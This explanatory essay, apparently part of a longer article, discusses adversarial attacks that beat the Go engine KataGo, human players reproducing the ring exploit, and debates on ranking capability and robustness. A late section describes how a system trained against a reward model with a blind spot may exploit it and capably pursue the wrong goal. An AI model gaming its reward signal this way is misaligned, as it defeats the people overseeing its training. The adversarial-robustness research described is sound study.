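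Their evidence for the shape itself comes from nine games, and they report finding it in all of them. One is the video game StarCraft II, for which they used the results of about 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. They caution that the shape there may reflect how DeepMind trained those players more than the game itself. The other eight are small board games, including Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. For each, they made about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far each one searched and its random choices, and included some that tried to lose. In 3 by 3 Go, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends, though even the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy. For tic-tac-toe, they also calculated the length of the cycle their proof guarantees among players that search to a given depth, which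 didn't require sampling any players. This length fell rapidly as the depth increased.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to Go on a full-size board. The relationship between cycles and playing strength also varies between games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games (2020)* reports that the number of cycles was strongly related to the players' strength in data from AlphaStar, unlike in board games such as Hex.

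The experiments on Go also left out the kind of player that beat KataGo, one trained to beat a particular opponent. All of the sampled players were general search programs. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn that a learning program searching for a way to beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that happens to work. They mention the exploits that people found against OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, and conclude that cycles may affect learning programs much more than they affect people.

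## Arguments over what the losses show about ranking by capability

KataGo's losses started an argument about the word "superhuman", which soon grew into one about how to compare players at all. Most people involved agreed on the results but disagreed about which opponents a ranking should count and how much help a winner may have had.

### The claim that no Go engine is superhuman

The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that strong people can beat the strongest engines, so the engines are not superhuman. An earlier version said that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that a game counts as solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. The blogger dropped the word but kept the argument. The blogger also wrote that players win by knowing something their opponent doesn't, and that the match score does not record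 where the knowledge came from.

Ordinary games still support ranking engines above professionals. Before the 2026 match in Seoul, Shin Jin-seo put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent, even with two handicap stones, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). The same report says that no professional now expects to beat an engine, and that the 2016 AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, would need three stones for an even game against today's KataGo. The Korea Times reported that some analysts thought a human might need as many as six. Shin's 2–1 win shows that those analysts were too pessimistic, but he still needed the two stones.

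Handicap results show that a single scale of strength fails badly here. Shin, the world's number one, won a match against KataGo after receiving two stones. Pelrine gave nine stones to a bot running KataGo and won. If these results measured strength, Pelrine would be eleven stones stronger than Shin, yet Shin would beat him in almost every even game. The engines and their settings differed, and Pelrine's nine-stone win was a single game, but adjusting by a few stones would still leave him far ahead of Shin.

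Adam Gleave, who managed the project that found the attack, told Scientific American that he had "definitely wrestled with" whether the engines still deserve to be called superhuman, and that the team had started to qualify the word with "typically". That qualification is fair because it limits the claim to ordinary games.

The blogger's claim about "the strongest AIs" held for KataGo's networks up to at least May 2024, but nobody knows whether it holds for the transformer networks that KataGo uses now.

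### Whether the cycle refutes the spinning-top view

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that Go becomes more transitive as players get better. The result conflicts with that idea only if the adversary counts as a highly skilled player.

By the usual standards it does not, since it ranks around 17 kyu, and the spinning-top hypothesis concerns loops among strong players.

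Loops that include a weak player are easy to imagine, and they can show almost nothing about skill at Go. Suppose KataGo always answers the same moves in the same way, and a beginner memorises one game that it lost. The beginner can beat KataGo by replaying the winner's moves but will lose to everyone else, including players KataGo beats.

The cyclic attack works without repeating specific sequences of moves. In a comment on the blog post, the research team wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first such exploit to win consistently against top programs that search deeply. The adversary wins in many different positions, and people can learn its method and use it against engines they have not practised on. The adversary has a real but very narrow skill that a player's rank does not measure.

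A loop that includes Pelrine would be harder for the spinning-top view to explain. KataGo beats top professionals, top professionals would beat Pelrine, and Pelrine beats KataGo. All three are skilled by ordinary standards, since even Pelrine, a 6 dan, is stronger than the great majority of people who play Go. But the claim that top professionals would beat Pelrine is based on ranks, not games, and Pelrine is still well below the professional elite. The loop would also disappear if a professional learned the attack, because that player could then beat both Pelrine and any engine that was still vulnerable.

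The hypothesis can also hold if KataGo is not near the top. The narrow tip of the spinning top represents nearly perfect play, and an engine that loses a won game by misjudging one ring of stones does not play nearly perfectly. In that case Wang and colleagues have no counterexample, but the hypothesis is much less useful. People hoped it would show that an engine with a high enough rating is no longer part of any cycles, and KataGo's rating was far above every human's when the adversary beat it.

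### How weak the weak side was

A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* called its title misleading because a training run, not a person, had found the strategy. The run was much like KataGo's and used 7 to 14 per cent as much computing. The blogger replied that the attack was no different from other preparation with a computer, and that if an engine found a refutation of an opening the chess champion Magnus Carlsen likes, and a player memorised it and won, nobody would say the engine had beaten Carlsen.

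The reader answered that a player who could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. The blogger pointed out that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the machine has to compress them into what chess players would call a tactic or a strategy, which the player still has to learn to apply. But the blogger accepted that if the machine's advice were two odd opening moves that somehow made Carlsen start playing at random, following it would not count as beating him.

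The ring attack is well short of that limit. Pelrine had to choose every move, hold enough of the board elsewhere and judge when the capture had become certain. But he and the adversary had considerable help, and the experiments show how well the exploit works without parts of it.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position. It had no such access to Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and won only a few per cent of its games against them. People did much better without access. Wang and colleagues stress that Pelrine did not see the engines' weights or move probabilities, or play many games against them. The attack carries over because the engines share a flaw, but someone has to query at least one of them first to find it. The team also pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which two unreleased engines, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudge ring positions as KataGo does. They added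 that an engine that misjudges a prepared position may still be hard to lead there from an empty board.

Attackers have an important advantage when their opponent does not change. After KataGo's networks trained on ring positions, the old adversaries soon won very few games, and attackers had to train again. People who play the same bot repeatedly on KGS have this advantage on a smaller scale, and Wang and colleagues remark that they are in a sense attacking it too.

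The fixed-rule programs, which needed no training, failed once KataGo had 4 visits. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw in that time. The 2,223 V100 days of computing therefore led to a discovery that ordinary use had not produced. Nobody has to repeat that computing, because a person can use the attack without a computer.

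Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero for relying on training and search that take a lot of computation. Its method, MADRID, keeps a varied collection of situations in which an agent goes wrong, without training an attacker. But such a situation, like the positions that Lan and colleagues edited, does not by itself give an opponent a way to win a game.

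The objection that the adversary had more computing power than KataGo applied, during play, only to the team's early attack. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news item on the website DeepLearning.AI, that adversary won 54 per cent of games when it searched 64 times as much as KataGo (4,096 visits against 64). The cyclic adversary won 72 per cent with 600 visits against KataGo's ten million.

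The same news item reports that a novice on the project beat the adversary but could not copy its strategy to beat KataGo. That strategy was apparently also the early attack, so the result does not settle whether a novice could learn the ring method. The blogger tells readers that they "personally probably can't" do it, and calls the recipe reliable for people with good basic skills. The team says the Bilibili poster also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand while giving them nine stones. Strong players outside the team can therefore carry out the attack, but the only report of an ordinary club player doing so is second-hand.

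The side that beat KataGo was weak at Go but knew a lot about one opponent. A ranking by general strength does not measure that kind of knowledge in either a person or a program.

### Three ways to rank the same players

A ranking can compare players by their average results, by their worst results, or by whether one does at least as well as another against every opponent. The table gives an example with five players. Two pairings use real results: the original cyclic adversary's 97 per cent win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against the KGS bot, which stands in for KataGo here. The other figures are assumptions that fit the players' ranks.

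| Wins by the player on the left | against KataGo | against a top professional | against Pelrine | against a novice | against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | – | 99% | 7% | 99% | 3% |
| Top professional | 1% | – | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Pelrine | 93% | 1% | – | 99% | 99% |
| Novice | 1% | 1% | 1% | – | 97% |
| Adversary | 97% | 1% | 1% | 3% | – |

**Average results.** If the population contains a hundred such professionals and one of each other player, and everyone plays everyone else equally often, KataGo wins 97 per cent of its games, a professional 51 per cent, Pelrine 4 per cent, and the novice and the adversary 2 per cent each. This is the order that most people expect. With only one professional, KataGo drops from first place to third although no player has changed, and the averages are about 75 per cent for the professional, 73 for Pelrine and 52 for KataGo.

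Rankings based on average results are still useful, because most opponents resemble the players whose games produced the ranking. KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it will beat almost anyone who plays normal Go, but the rating cannot predict results against an opponent unlike any of those players.

Ranking players by their worst result, the lowest figure in each row, gives KataGo 3 per cent and everyone else 1 per cent. This hardly separates a world-class professional from a novice, because each loses almost every game to some opponent. To be useful, a worst-case ranking has to limit the opponents it considers.

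One possible measure is a player's worst result against opponents with a lower average in the large population. KataGo ranks last on this measure with 3 per cent, while the professional and Pelrine each have 99 per cent. But the comparison favours people, because nobody has trained an adversary against a professional. Doing so would hardly be possible, since the original cyclic adversary needed about a million games and a person would change their play long before then.

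Another option is to limit the computing power an attacker may use, as Tseng and colleagues do. This gives a usable ranking, though its figures depend on which attackers someone has tried. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the same difficulty in other learning problems. Attack settings that worked against one defence often failed against others, so the paper recommends testing each agent against many varied attackers.

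The paper also suggests using conditional value at risk, a measure between the average and the worst case that averages the results over a chosen share of the worst attackers. According to the paper, the mean over all attackers is misleading because it can hide a catastrophic failure, and the single worst result is sometimes too conservative when less is at stake.

For example, the last of the nine defenders in the KataGo experiments, playing with 4,096 visits, won 41 per cent of games against the ninth attacker, 95 per cent against the stalling adversary and 96 per cent against the atari adversary. Its mean is 77 per cent, its worst result 41 per cent, and the average of its worst two results 68 per cent. It would be reasonable to go by the mean when choosing an engine for casual play and by the worst result when betting money on a game.

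One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent. In the table, the professional and Pelrine both dominate the novice, but no other player dominates anyone. KataGo does not dominate even the novice, because the novice beats the adversary and KataGo does not. KataGo does better than the adversary against everyone else in the table, but loses to the adversary. No player beats all the others.

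Average and worst-case rankings differ in Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game, as well as in Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents that were closely matched head to head. When the researchers trained an attacker against each, the agents were 28 points apart, presumably in win rate. The researchers ran only one attack per defence, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even the head-to-head comparison was hard, because 1,000 games left a margin of error of 3 points either way. The researchers had to fix the number of games in advance and play large matches to confirm a small edge over a rival agent.

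### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues developed this argument in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, writing that Go should be a favourable place to build a robust system. Go engines far exceed human performance on average, which image classifiers and language models struggle to do. An attacker can only make legal moves, which limits how it can attack. Because Go is a contest by nature, an engine does not have to trade ordinary performance for resistance to attack. They conclude that robustness will probably be harder still to achieve in open-ended uses, and that developers can't rely on greater capability and simple defences to provide it.

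This inference is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because some features of Go help an attacker. One capture can decide the game, and the attacker has a hundred or more moves to prepare it. KataGo also learned almost entirely from games against itself, which hardly ever contained large rings of stones. A system trained on more varied material may have fewer gaps of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable and call for tests of strong systems in other games and settings.

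Recent work supplies some of those tests. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together and share a score. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. A partner could get such a result just by refusing to help, so the researchers designed their method to exclude sabotage. The result extends the problem from contests to cooperation, though only in a very small simulated kitchen.

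*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in seven small games and other environments, including simplified forms of poker. Its attacker removes some of the agent's legal moves at chosen moments. In one family of poker games, the advantage of carefully chosen moments over random ones grew from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training. These results show that self-play agents are brittle in general, but they provide little evidence about losing to a weak player under the normal rules of Go, where nobody has the attacker's power to remove moves.

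The team also applies its argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's article for a wider audience, gives the example of a reward model, a network that scores another system's behaviour during training. If the reward model has a blind spot, training may lead the other system to exploit it and capably pursue the wrong goal. Such training resembles victim-play in that it searches for whatever produces a high score against a fixed network, so this can happen without a malicious attacker.

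KataGo's losses are evidence against the broader claim that a much more capable system will reliably beat less capable opponents, whatever they try. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself in which to find its weaknesses, could examine millions of positions before a move, and was rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. It still had the flaw, and a program that loses to novices won most of its games against KataGo's deepest searches. Search helped but did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues compare it to methods that let language models consider alternatives and reflect on their answers, which some researchers hope will make those models more robust.

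However, nearly all the evidence comes from one game and one training method, since every engine that lost follows the AlphaZero design. Other methods have produced strong programs for other games. Counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better each alternative would have done, has produced programs that beat professional poker players. Another method found an approximate equilibrium for Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Both research teams suggest that these methods could lead to robustness, but nobody has built a top Go engine with them and attacked it.

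One reader of the blog post was optimistic about the same facts. The reader wrote that an AI researcher had used AI to find a weakness in a class of AI systems, and that people could now remove it "in a way that probably generalizes". The discovery did lead to quick defences against every known attack, but they have generalised poorly so far, because new ring attacks beat each defended network in the 2024 experiments.

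The blogger had said that KataGo might have one or two faults that some extra training could fix, or so many that a new adversary would always find another. The later results fit neither possibility well, because most of the attacks that work against deep search use the same fault, the misjudged ring, and extra training has fixed only particular versions of it.

The losses also bear on whether a capable system will learn the concepts that people use. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. The blogger counted KataGo's flaw as evidence against it, since the safety of groups is basic to Go and KataGo learned something that only resembles it. David Wu replied that the wrong rule for counting liberties is easier to compute and nearly always gives the right answer. Another reader had the opposite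 intuition to the blogger's, and saw adversarial play as a further round of natural abstraction, applied to the smaller space of errors in KataGo's concepts. Both readings are compatible with the results. But if Wu is right, a system can perform excellently for years with a nearly correct concept before someone looks for the cases where it fails.

How far the result applies elsewhere probably depends most on whether the stronger side can adapt. A professional who lost a ring this way would look for the mistake and avoid it in the next game, but a frozen network will repeat it. A capable system that learned from its losses might therefore be much harder to exploit than KataGo. Wang and colleagues, however, think the common case in practice is a fixed system that users can run as often as they like.
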